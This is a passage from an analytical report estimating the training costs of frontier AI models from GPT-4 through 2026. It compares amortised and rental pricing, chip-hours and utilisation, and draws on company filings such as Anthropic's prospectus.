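The low estimate is a manufacturing cost. It starts from the estimated $8,665 cost of making an H100, including its share of the server and network. That figure is scaled down to the TPU v4's lower speed, then multiplied by 1.48 because the TPU v4 came out more than a year earlier, when a given amount of performance cost more. The result is $3,570 per TPU v4 with its server, including $2,203 for the chip itself. This is probably too low because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip, the fee of Google's design partner Broadcom, and the disadvantage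 of making fewer chips than Nvidia does.

The high estimate is what the chip would have sold for if Google had put it on the market. Based on the prices of Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) of similar speed and age, that would be $12,119. This is probably too high, because it includes a seller's markup that Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

The study takes the geometric mean of the low and high estimates (the square root of their product), which is $5,176. This is about 2.35 times the low estimate, and the high estimate is about 2.35 times this value. The geometric mean is a sensible choice when you know a quantity only to within a multiple, but it is still a guess about where the true value lies between the two estimates, and no evidence from Google supports it.

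The remaining steps are the same as for GPT-4. The server and network factors bring the cost per TPU to about $10,400, a third of the $30,600 for an A100. By the formula, each TPU was worth $5,500 when training began, two years after the chip's release. Over 125 million chip-hours, the hardware loses $25 million in value. Cottier and colleagues put the cluster's power capacity at about 35 megawatts and the average draw of a TPU at 43% of its rating, so 100 days of electricity cost about $3 million. The total is $28 million, close to their published $30 million.

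Buying the 52,000 chips with their servers and network would have cost about $540 million on the same assumptions. Given the study's error range for TPUs, the true figure could be from about $110 million to $2.2 billion.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 49% of it, the highest share of the four models in the study. With computing for the whole project at 2.2 times the final run, the total comes to around $130 million. They think the staff share may be too high because Google listed 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI listed for GPT-4. The study counted 428 of them at only about 1% of their working time, but even that may be too much.

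### Why GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra change places

By rental cost, Gemini Ultra was almost two and a half times as expensive as GPT-4. By amortised cost it was a quarter cheaper. Both comparisons use the same two training runs, and the reversal comes from the price of a chip-hour:

| | GPT-4 (A100) | Gemini Ultra (TPU v4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 57 million | 125 million |
| Amortised cost per chip-hour | $0.69 | $0.23 |
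| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.37 | $1.53 |

Gemini Ultra needed about 2.2 times as many chip-hours. An outside customer would have paid roughly the same for an hour on either chip, which makes sense because the two are almost equally fast. But Google's own cost depends on what the chip costs to make. If the estimate of $5,176 per chip is right, Google got nearly 90% of an A100's speed for about a third of the price, which more than made up for the extra hours.

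Cost estimates based on rental prices are usually twice as high as those based on amortised hardware costs. That is true of GPT-4, but for Gemini Ultra the ratio is more than six, because the rental price includes the margin that Nvidia would have earned on a comparable chip. Google keeps that margin when it trains on its own hardware.

The rental ranking is fairly robust. Gemini Ultra's chip-hours or hourly price would have to be less than half of what the AI Index assumed to bring its cost down to GPT-4's $78 million. The amortised ranking could easily flip. Gemini Ultra's run cost about $14 million if Google paid $2,203 per TPU v4, and $62 million if it paid $12,119. The two models cost the same at around $7,500 per TPU. Had the study used the ordinary average of its low and high estimates, $7,161, Gemini Ultra would have come to $38 million, almost the same as GPT-4. Using the smaller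 chip count for GPT-4 would also close most of the gap, by lowering GPT-4's estimate.

The study's error range for GPT-4's amortised cost is $12 million to $160 million, and its range for Gemini Ultra's is $6 million to $150 million. These ranges overlap too much to show which run cost more.

Our World in Data's data page shows GPT-4 as the more expensive model because it uses the amortised figures for hardware and energy, while news articles that draw on the AI Index put Gemini Ultra's cost well above GPT-4's. Neither source is mistaken, but a figure from one can't be meaningfully compared with a figure from the other. Setting GPT-4's $40 million from Our World in Data beside Gemini Ultra's $191 million from the AI Index, for instance, would wrongly suggest that costs rose almost fivefold in nine months.

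### Llama 3.1 405B: good hours and a doubtful price

Meta disclosed far more about how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, than OpenAI or Google did about their models. The model card, an information sheet released with the model, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B version. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training on up to 16,384 chips. The FLOP figure can be checked in the same way as GPT-4's, but the calculation is simpler because every token passes through all the parameters. Six operations per parameter per token, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, give 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

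The two documents are roughly consistent. At full speed, 30.84 million H100-hours would yield 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the reported FLOP count implies an average utilisation of 35%. The paper reports 38 to 43% during pre-training. The difference probably reflects interruptions and work other than pre-training, which use chip time without adding to the FLOP count.

Training time is a less reliable guide to chip-hours than Meta's own total of 30.84 million. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition says that the model took about 90 days to train. If all 16,384 chips had run throughout, that would make 35 million chip-hours, 15% more than Meta counted. But the model was trained on "up to" 16,384 chips, which implies that fewer were running at times.

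The price per chip-hour is the problem in estimating Llama 3.1's cost. Tom's Hardware, in its coverage of the 2025 AI Index, puts the model's cost at $170 million. Dividing that by 30.84 million chip-hours gives $5.51 per H100-hour.

That is a plausible list price at a large cloud company, but a big developer is unlikely to pay that much. In 2023 Patel and Wong assumed $2 per H100-hour when estimating the cost of repeating GPT-4's training on newer chips. Epoch AI later used roughly the same price for xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4. At $2 per hour, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, little more than a third of the AI Index figure.

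Meta owned its training clusters, so it didn't pay a rental price for them. The study by Cottier and colleagues ends with models from 2023, but its method is easy to apply to Llama 3.1. The main uncertainty is what Meta paid for its hardware. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that the servers for a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost more than $4 billion, or at least $40,000 per chip. Including the network raises that to about $49,400. If we start instead from Epoch AI's 2023 price of $30,000 for a single H100 and apply the usual factors, we get $60,500 per chip.

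Training probably began in early 2024, a little over a year after the chips became available. By the formula, they had about 68% of their value left at that point, and the run used up $38 million to $47 million of what remained. Electricity brings the amortised cost to between $41 million and $50 million. Buying all 16,384 chips with their servers and network would have cost $0.8 billion to $1 billion, about as much as the hardware for GPT-4.

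The choice of price also affects claims about growth. Tom's Hardware reports that the cost of Meta's flagship model rose from $3 million to $170 million in one generation, the largest jump among the developers it compares, whose average increase was 28-fold. That is a 57-fold rise, but it would be about 21-fold at $2 per H100-hour. Meta's costs did rise steeply because it trained a much bigger model on far more data, but the price assumed for the second run could account for over half of the 57-fold figure.

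### The three models on a common basis

The table compares the estimates. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published inputs, either above or in the next paragraph, because the sources discussed here give no estimate of that kind.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the main inputs | Leak | Inference | Developer |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
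| Chip-hours | 57 million A100* | 125 million TPU v4* | 30.84 million H100 |
| Amortised cost | $40 million | $30 million | $41–50 million* |
| Rental cost, AI Index | $78 million | $191 million | $170 million |
| Hourly price implied by the AI Index | $1.37* | $1.53* | $5.51* |
| Rental cost at a lower price | $63 million (about $1) | no estimate | $62 million ($2)* |
| Purchase cost | $800 million | $540 million* | $0.8–1 billion* |
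| Whole development | $140–190 million* | about $130 million* | no estimate |
| Same run on H100s at $2 | $30 million* | $70 million* | $53 million* |

In the last row, every run is priced as if the developer had rented H100s at $2 an hour and achieved 40% utilisation, so only the amount of computing varies. Llama 3.1 comes to $53 million in this row and $62 million three rows up because 40% is higher than the 35% utilisation implied by Meta's total. For GPT-4, Patel and Wong gave an even lower figure, $21.5 million, based on 8,192 H100s running for 55 days. With 16-bit numbers, the usual format at the time, that would require 56% utilisation, so they probably assumed the faster 8-bit format.

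Calculating the cost of each run on the same terms shows how large the runs were relative to one another, but it gives little indication of what anyone spent at the time. For example, OpenAI could not have rented H100s for GPT-4, because the chip had barely been announced when training started.

The AI Index cost estimates also track computing fairly closely. Dividing each cost by the number of operations gives $3.64 per 10¹⁸ operations for GPT-4, $3.83 for Gemini Ultra and $4.47 for Llama 3.1. The three costs therefore rank in the same order as the amounts of computing, with Gemini Ultra the largest run and GPT-4 the smallest. The estimates also imply that an outside customer paying list prices would have needed roughly $100 million to $200 million to match either of the larger two.

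The price per operation should have fallen between 2022 and 2024. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, and Patel and Wong priced it at only twice as much per hour. The AI Index figures imply that an H100 cost four times as much per hour. At Patel and Wong's prices, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 cost almost the same to train, although Llama 3.1 took nearly 1.8 times as much computing. At the AI Index's prices, Llama 3.1 cost more than twice as much as GPT-4. So most of the apparent increase from $78 million to $170 million depends on whether developers paid close to the list price for H100s, and large ones almost certainly did not.

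In order of release, the three estimates are $78 million, $191 million and $170 million. People also quote them in ascending order, which makes them look like a trend. Three runs are too few to support a growth rate in any case, and these used three kinds of chip, one of them priced at a rate its owner never paid. Cottier and colleagues fitted their growth rates to eight years of models, 41 by amortised cost and 36 by rental cost, so an error in the price of any one chip would matter much less.

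## How estimates rose to two to five hundred million dollars

The usual cost estimate for a frontier training run in 2026 is $200 million to $500 million. No developer appears to have published that range, so any evidence for it has to come from estimates of individual runs, almost all of which are for models released in 2025.

### Grok 4 and the top of the range

The upper end of this range matches the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips for 102 days. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip per hour, the median cost estimate is $490 million.

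Epoch AI also calculated what the run would cost an owner of the chips. It estimated how long the hardware would hold its value, charged the run for its share of that period, and added $25 million to $62 million for electricity, based on 310 million kilowatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents each. The total was again $490 million.

Both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement supports only the price of about $2 per hour. The chip-hours are less certain than the price. xAI's public statements were often vague, so Epoch AI had to start from what xAI had revealed about the previous model, Grok 3, and make an assumption about how much the company had scaled up. The price range alone puts the cost between $467 million and $541 million, while an error of a third in the chip-hours would change it by about $160 million.

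The figure of 246 million H100-hours does not seem to fit Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed, that many hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so xAI would have needed 57% utilisation. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, and Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 imply 35%. Epoch AI's summary of the Grok 4 estimate gives no reason for the high value.

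xAI may have trained with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit peak, so the same run would need only 28% of it. That would be unremarkable, since Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training when it priced Chinese models.

Reinforcement learning makes an average utilisation of 57% harder to believe if xAI used 16-bit numbers. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it used ten times as much computing on this phase for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If the phase took a quarter of the chip-hours at 15% utilisation, the rest of the run would have needed 71% to reach that average.

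If xAI did not use 8-bit training, either the FLOP figure for Grok 4 is too high or the chip-hour figure is too low. Epoch AI calculated its $490 million cost estimate from the chip-hours, so the estimate holds if those are right. In that case, at 40% utilisation, training took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the FLOP figure is right instead, xAI needed 351 million chip-hours at the same utilisation, which would have cost about $700 million.

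### Twelve times the cost of GPT-4

Grok 4's estimated training cost of $490 million is about twelve times GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute, so each operation cost roughly half as much.

| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| Chip-hours | 57 million A100 | 246 million H100 | 4.3 |
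| Cost per chip-hour | $0.70 | $1.99 | 2.8 |
| Total cost | $40 million | $490 million | 12 |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ operations | $1.90 | $0.98 | 0.5 |

Better chips explain little of that saving. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4, but an hour on one costs 2.8 times as much in these estimates, so each operation is only about a tenth cheaper. The rest of the saving comes from utilisation rising from about a third to the doubtful 57%. If Grok 4's utilisation was 40% instead, training compute grew 17-fold and the cost per operation fell by about a quarter.

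The two estimates behind the twelvefold increase also depreciate chips differently. The GPT-4 estimate treats the A100s as almost two years old, whereas Epoch AI appears to have treated Grok 4's hardware as newly bought. With the GPT-4 formula and the H100 prices used above for Llama 3.1, Grok 4 would have cost about $270 million to $320 million, or seven to eight times as much as GPT-4. Rental estimates, which were $63 million and $78 million for GPT-4, give a similar ratio. The increase is therefore better described as six- to eightfold.

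In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run over time, and finds a roughly tenfold rise from GPT-4 to July 2026, adjusted for inflation to 2023 dollars.

### The lower part of the range

For most other models of 2025, the cost can only be estimated from the training compute, using an assumed utilisation and price. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million, so $200 million to $500 million would pay for about 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table applies this conversion to compute estimates from Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

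| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Cost at 40% and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | $51 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | $48 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | speculative | $70 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | $90 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | $210 million |
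| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high-precision | $650 million |

Anthropic's remarks offer a partial check on the conversion. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which fits the $51 million in the table. Epoch AI had inferred that model's compute from its test scores, so the two figures are independent. The match for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't serve as a check, because Epoch AI worked backwards from a similar remark about that model's cost. Willison (2025) quotes the remark, which Anthropic made to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The company added that its future models would be much bigger.

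One of the leading models of early 2025 therefore cost far less than $200 million. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is the first Claude model that might fall within the $200 million to $500 million range, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI reasoned that it was larger than the Sonnet models and could be comparable to GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. It estimated the training compute at 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes to between $70 million and $280 million at the prices in the table.

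Grok 3 has the best-supported compute figure in the table, because Epoch AI could use xAI's statements about its hardware and training time. However, its estimated cost is above the range of $200 million to $500 million. At the 57% utilisation implied for Grok 4, Grok 3 would have cost about $450 million, so the doubt about Grok 4 applies to both models.

Estimates vary most for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The compute figure gives $90 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million for pre-training as an illustration, but adds in a note that the true cost was probably only slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Running that many chips for 100 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $190 million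 to $480 million, almost exactly the range usually given for 2026.

The cluster is a better starting point than the FLOP estimate, because Epoch AI says it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its FLOP. If a cluster of that size ran for 100 days, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean a utilisation of only 7 to 19%, so the FLOP estimate is probably too low.

Google's models provide no cost estimate for the range, because Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't estimate by how much. A run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only $14 million.

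### Why GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and probably used less computing power to train it than it had used for GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much computing power as the one before.

Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained this way needs about a tenth of the pre-training to perform equally well. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new techniques produces a model as good as one that took $200 million and $2 million without them. The tenfold estimate is rough, is based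 on limited data, and varies between tests.

This explains how a cheaper model could outperform GPT-4.5, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 itself and get something better still. Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time and computing power for experiments. Every experiment takes longer and costs more on a larger model, and reinforcement learning also needs good practice tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 had probably been an earlier attempt to build it.

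OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that the company had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. By You's estimate, a pre-training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have used 800,000 H100s for months. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000, so OpenAI would have had to set aside around half its chips for three months. It also needed those chips to run experiments and serve its models.

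GPT-5 wasn't necessarily cheaper to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computing on GPT-5 once experiments are included. A bigger run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than had been used for any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Developers could not save money this way for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would add heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

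### GPT-6 Astra and the 2026 range

That prediction proved right. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, from the generation after the H100. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the number at 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* at one point says 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 chips and the total would be 7.2 million.

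Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, based on 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is sound, as these inputs give $540 million to $1.01 billion. The duration is the weakest input because Infobae names no source for it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports many test scores but no training time, FLOP or cost.

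The hourly price is easier to test. Infobae calculates that 400,000 such chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling, or 3 kilowatts each. In the Epoch AI cost model described earlier, a one-gigawatt site costs $7 billion to $13 billion a year, depending on how long the equipment lasts. At 3 kilowatts per chip, that is about $2.40 to $4.45 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's lower allowance for cooling power reduces the range to between $1.80 and $3.30. Infobae's prices are plausible with either cooling figure.

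If all 100,000 chips ran throughout, the cost would pass $500 million after 83 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, or after 60 days at $3.50. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and leading models can take longer. Astra could still have cost less than $500 million if the run was short, if many of the chips joined late, or if OpenAI paid very little for them. At $1.80 per chip-hour, for example, 90 days would cost $390 million. But these cases are less likely, so Astra probably cost more than $500 million.

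Astra's training run was probably also larger than Grok 4's. Each Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 Blackwell chips would reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, and 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ in Infobae's 90 to 120 days. In 2025, You had expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

The costs of the other leading models of 2026 are harder to estimate. Anthropic had promised much bigger models and could afford them, having spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But we can't tell from that total how much went into Claude Mythos or Claude Fable 5, its leading models that year. If one of them took three times as much computing as Claude Opus 4, or 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have cost $630 million on H100s at $2 an hour, but only $320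 million to $440 million on Blackwell chips at Infobae's prices. A developer could thus have used much more computing than in 2025 and still have spent between $200 million and $500 million.

The cost of xAI's newer models also can't be estimated without knowing how many chips were used to train them and for how many days. Epoch AI describes Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which now belongs to SpaceX, as the world's largest AI data centre, but its size only limits how large a training run there could be. None of the estimates discussed here covers Google's Gemini 4 or any model trained at Colossus 2.

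### A pause in growth or a lack of disclosure

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, although the model was more than a year old. Either developers had stopped training bigger models or outsiders could no longer identify the larger runs.

Growth in training compute slowed for a while. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as that model. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, and that xAI's Grok 4 used only about 9% more than Grok 3.

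Some newer models may not have needed a large run of their own. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, suggests that Anthropic built its Opus models from 4.0 to 4.8 on a single pre-trained model. Anthropic kept its prices the same, which would make sense if the models were the same size. But it also changed the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which is awkward to do without pre-training a new model. The post treats this as evidence against the guess, though not decisive. If the guess is right, each new version added only the cost of its post-training, and counting releases would greatly overstate the number of expensive runs.

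The evidence that disclosure has declined is stronger. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, 19 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of these 19 has a high-precision estimate, while nine of the other 14 do. All ten entries marked speculative are for models that the three companies released in or after September 2024, and Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of them. The 2026 AI Index's finding about undisclosed training details concerns the same three companies, which suggests that disclosure had not improved by then.

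Epoch AI's fallback method, inferring training compute from test scores, has also stopped working for the newest models. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method on models trained to reason at length, as most leading models now are, because they do extra computing while answering, which changes the relationship between training compute and scores. A developer that doesn't disclose its hardware can therefore train a record-breaking model without changing the record in Epoch AI's database. Poleg's chart relies on the same database, so it isn't independent evidence of whether costs have levelled off.

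Epoch AI's projections are also hard to reconcile with a long plateau. Epoch AI identified Grok 3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and calculated that, if the trend continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Training each one on H100s would cost $140 million or more, which would put many of them in or near the usual price range. The pause of 2025 may have made this extrapolation inaccurate.

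The pause looks real for 2025, when OpenAI was short of chips and had a cheaper way to improve its models. But it does not explain well why the record was still unchanged in September 2026, because OpenAI had by then announced a run on hardware that could overtake Grok 4 in about two months. A range of $200 million to $500 million is reasonable for the larger runs behind 2025 models, but the largest runs of 2026 probably cost more than $500 million.

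## What company accounts say about spending on training

The estimates so far are based on chips, days and prices, but the developers of the largest 2026 models keep most of those figures secret. Outsiders can also estimate the cost of a single model from the total computing spending in a company's accounts, if they know roughly what share went to final runs. Information on total spending became much better in late 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The share is still less certain, because the best evidence for it comes from 2024 and from much smaller companies.

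### Why the final run is the smaller part

Before a developer commits tens of thousands of chips to a three-month training run, it trains many small models to find out which design, mix of data and settings will work at that scale. It then tests the most promising ideas on larger models. Each experiment costs little compared with the final run, but if each uses 1% of the final run's compute, 200 of them cost twice as much as that run. Denain and Wu add that companies also use research compute to train models they never release and to run existing models that write synthetic data, which is text for new models to learn from.

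To measure how much research spending goes to final training runs, Denain and Wu compared the two amounts for MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. They took the research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' stock-market filings. For the final runs, they converted the FLOP used to train each published model to dollars with the rental equation described earlier. They matched a year of spending to the models released in the year that began three months later, because a company pays for training some time before the release. For OpenAI, they took both amounts from an earlier Epoch AI estimate rather than the company's accounts.

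| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs in dollars (share × total) | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The OpenAI figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5. Renting that model's cluster for 100 days would have cost $190 million to $480 million, so its training run alone could account for nearly all the money in the last row.

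MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. It depends on the cost of training Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute the company didn't publish. Denain and Wu estimate that cost at between $5 million and $51 million. They chose a middle value of $18 million, partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the remaining models, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

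Denain and Wu's total of $141 million for MiniMax's research compute may also be too low. It covers the first nine months of 2025 and the quarter before, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for those nine months alone. MiniMax must have spent something in the extra quarter, so if the nine-month figure is right, the true total was higher and the share lower than 22.6%.

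Z.ai's share is probably a little too high as well, because its disclosed research compute covers only fees paid to outside providers, and the company also owns and leases some equipment.

All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs get more computation per dollar because chips sit idle more often during research, between experiments or while somebody looks for a bug. If final runs took 10% of the money and ran at 35% utilisation, while everything else ran at 20%, they would account for 16% of the FLOP.

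Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares, since they can copy what worked for the leaders and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would be a cheap way to learn from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right, and two of the three shares each depend on a single model.

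### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million leaves out

The most widely quoted training cost of any model is the $5.576 million reported for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. This figure does not measure the same thing as the billions that American developers spend, though commentators have often compared the two.

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 is believable as the price of the final run at $2 per chip-hour. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training took about 2.66 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours, which implies 35% utilisation of the H800's 16-bit peak. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 imply the same utilisation.

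DeepSeek said in its technical report on V3 that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the hardware by the hour. The run used 2,048 H800 chips. If each cost as much as an H100, the cluster, including servers and network, cost $100 million to $125 million at the prices used earlier for Llama 3.1.

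The shares in the table allow a rough estimate of the research cost missing from the $5.6 million figure for V3's final run. If that run took 10 to 23% of the total research compute, the total cost was $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek has not published the total, and this calculation charges all the research to one model. Even $58 million would be little by American standards. But the fair comparison for $5.6 million is another final run at the same hourly price, not a whole company's budget. V3 is still impressive by that measure, since the final run of Llama 3.1 405B comes to $62 million, about eleven times as much.

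### Salaries

Cottier and colleagues found a staff share of 29 to 49% for four models, but they had to guess how much of each contributor's time went into the work. The Chinese companies' accounts allow a comparison without such guesses, although it covers everyone on the payroll.

According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025. Staff therefore made up 25% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, both just below that range.

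Most of the difference could come from how the two sources price computing. MiniMax and Z.ai mostly rent their chips, so their accounts show rental prices, while Cottier and colleagues used amortised costs, which are about half as high on average. Halving the two companies' research compute costs would raise the staff shares to 40% and 44%. The older range may still be about right for smaller developers if computing is priced at amortised cost.

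### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. No other leading developer of language models had published such detailed accounts. The prospectus gives a total for compute and infrastructure and a separate figure for the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, but it has no line for training.

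Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates what is left for training by subtraction:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

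The last row is a minimum because Tom's Hardware subtracts the most that free access could have cost. If free access cost nothing, $6.57 billion would remain for the first half of 2026. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* reports that the Financial Times came to a similar split, with about a quarter of Anthropic's computing serving paying customers and the rest going to research and training.

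The remainder covers more than "research and training," however. It includes all use of Claude by Anthropic's employees. It probably also includes some idle time, because Anthropic records the expense when capacity becomes available, not when it is used. The company treats its chips as one pool and doesn't disclose how it divides their cost, so another accountant might split it differently between serving and research.

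Spending on serving models slightly more than doubled in a year, while the remainder grew almost fivefold. Anthropic said customers wanted more computing than it could supply. It could have served more of them by doing less research, so the size of the remainder was partly its choice.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown very quickly. Epoch AI puts it at $433 million in 2023, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives $7.33 billion for 2025, three times as much as in 2024. According to the prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $2.08 for each dollar of compute, which implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on compute. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which leaves $9.9 billion for the third quarter after subtracting the first two.

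| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

If the fourth quarter of 2026 costs no more than the third, the total for the year will be almost $29 billion, four times the 2025 total.

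Part of the third-quarter increase came from higher prices rather than more computing. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that $5 billion of the quarter's spending went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic called significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements, without saying by how much. If it paid one and a half times the multi-year price, and bought no short-term capacity in the second quarter, the same computing would have cost $8.2 billion under multi-year agreements. The increase over the second quarter would then have been 47% rather than 77%.

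Anthropic's other expenses came to $15.7 billion over the nine months, but that total includes more than staff costs. In the first half, the company spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, mostly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the third quarter, it also recorded a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme.

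Headcount is a better guide to how staff's share of the cost is changing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, 170% more than a year earlier. Its quarterly compute bill rose 382% over the same year. Unless the average employee became nearly 80% more expensive, which is possible at a company that pays partly in fast-rising shares, staff now account for a smaller share of the cost than in 2025.

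### OpenAI's $50 billion

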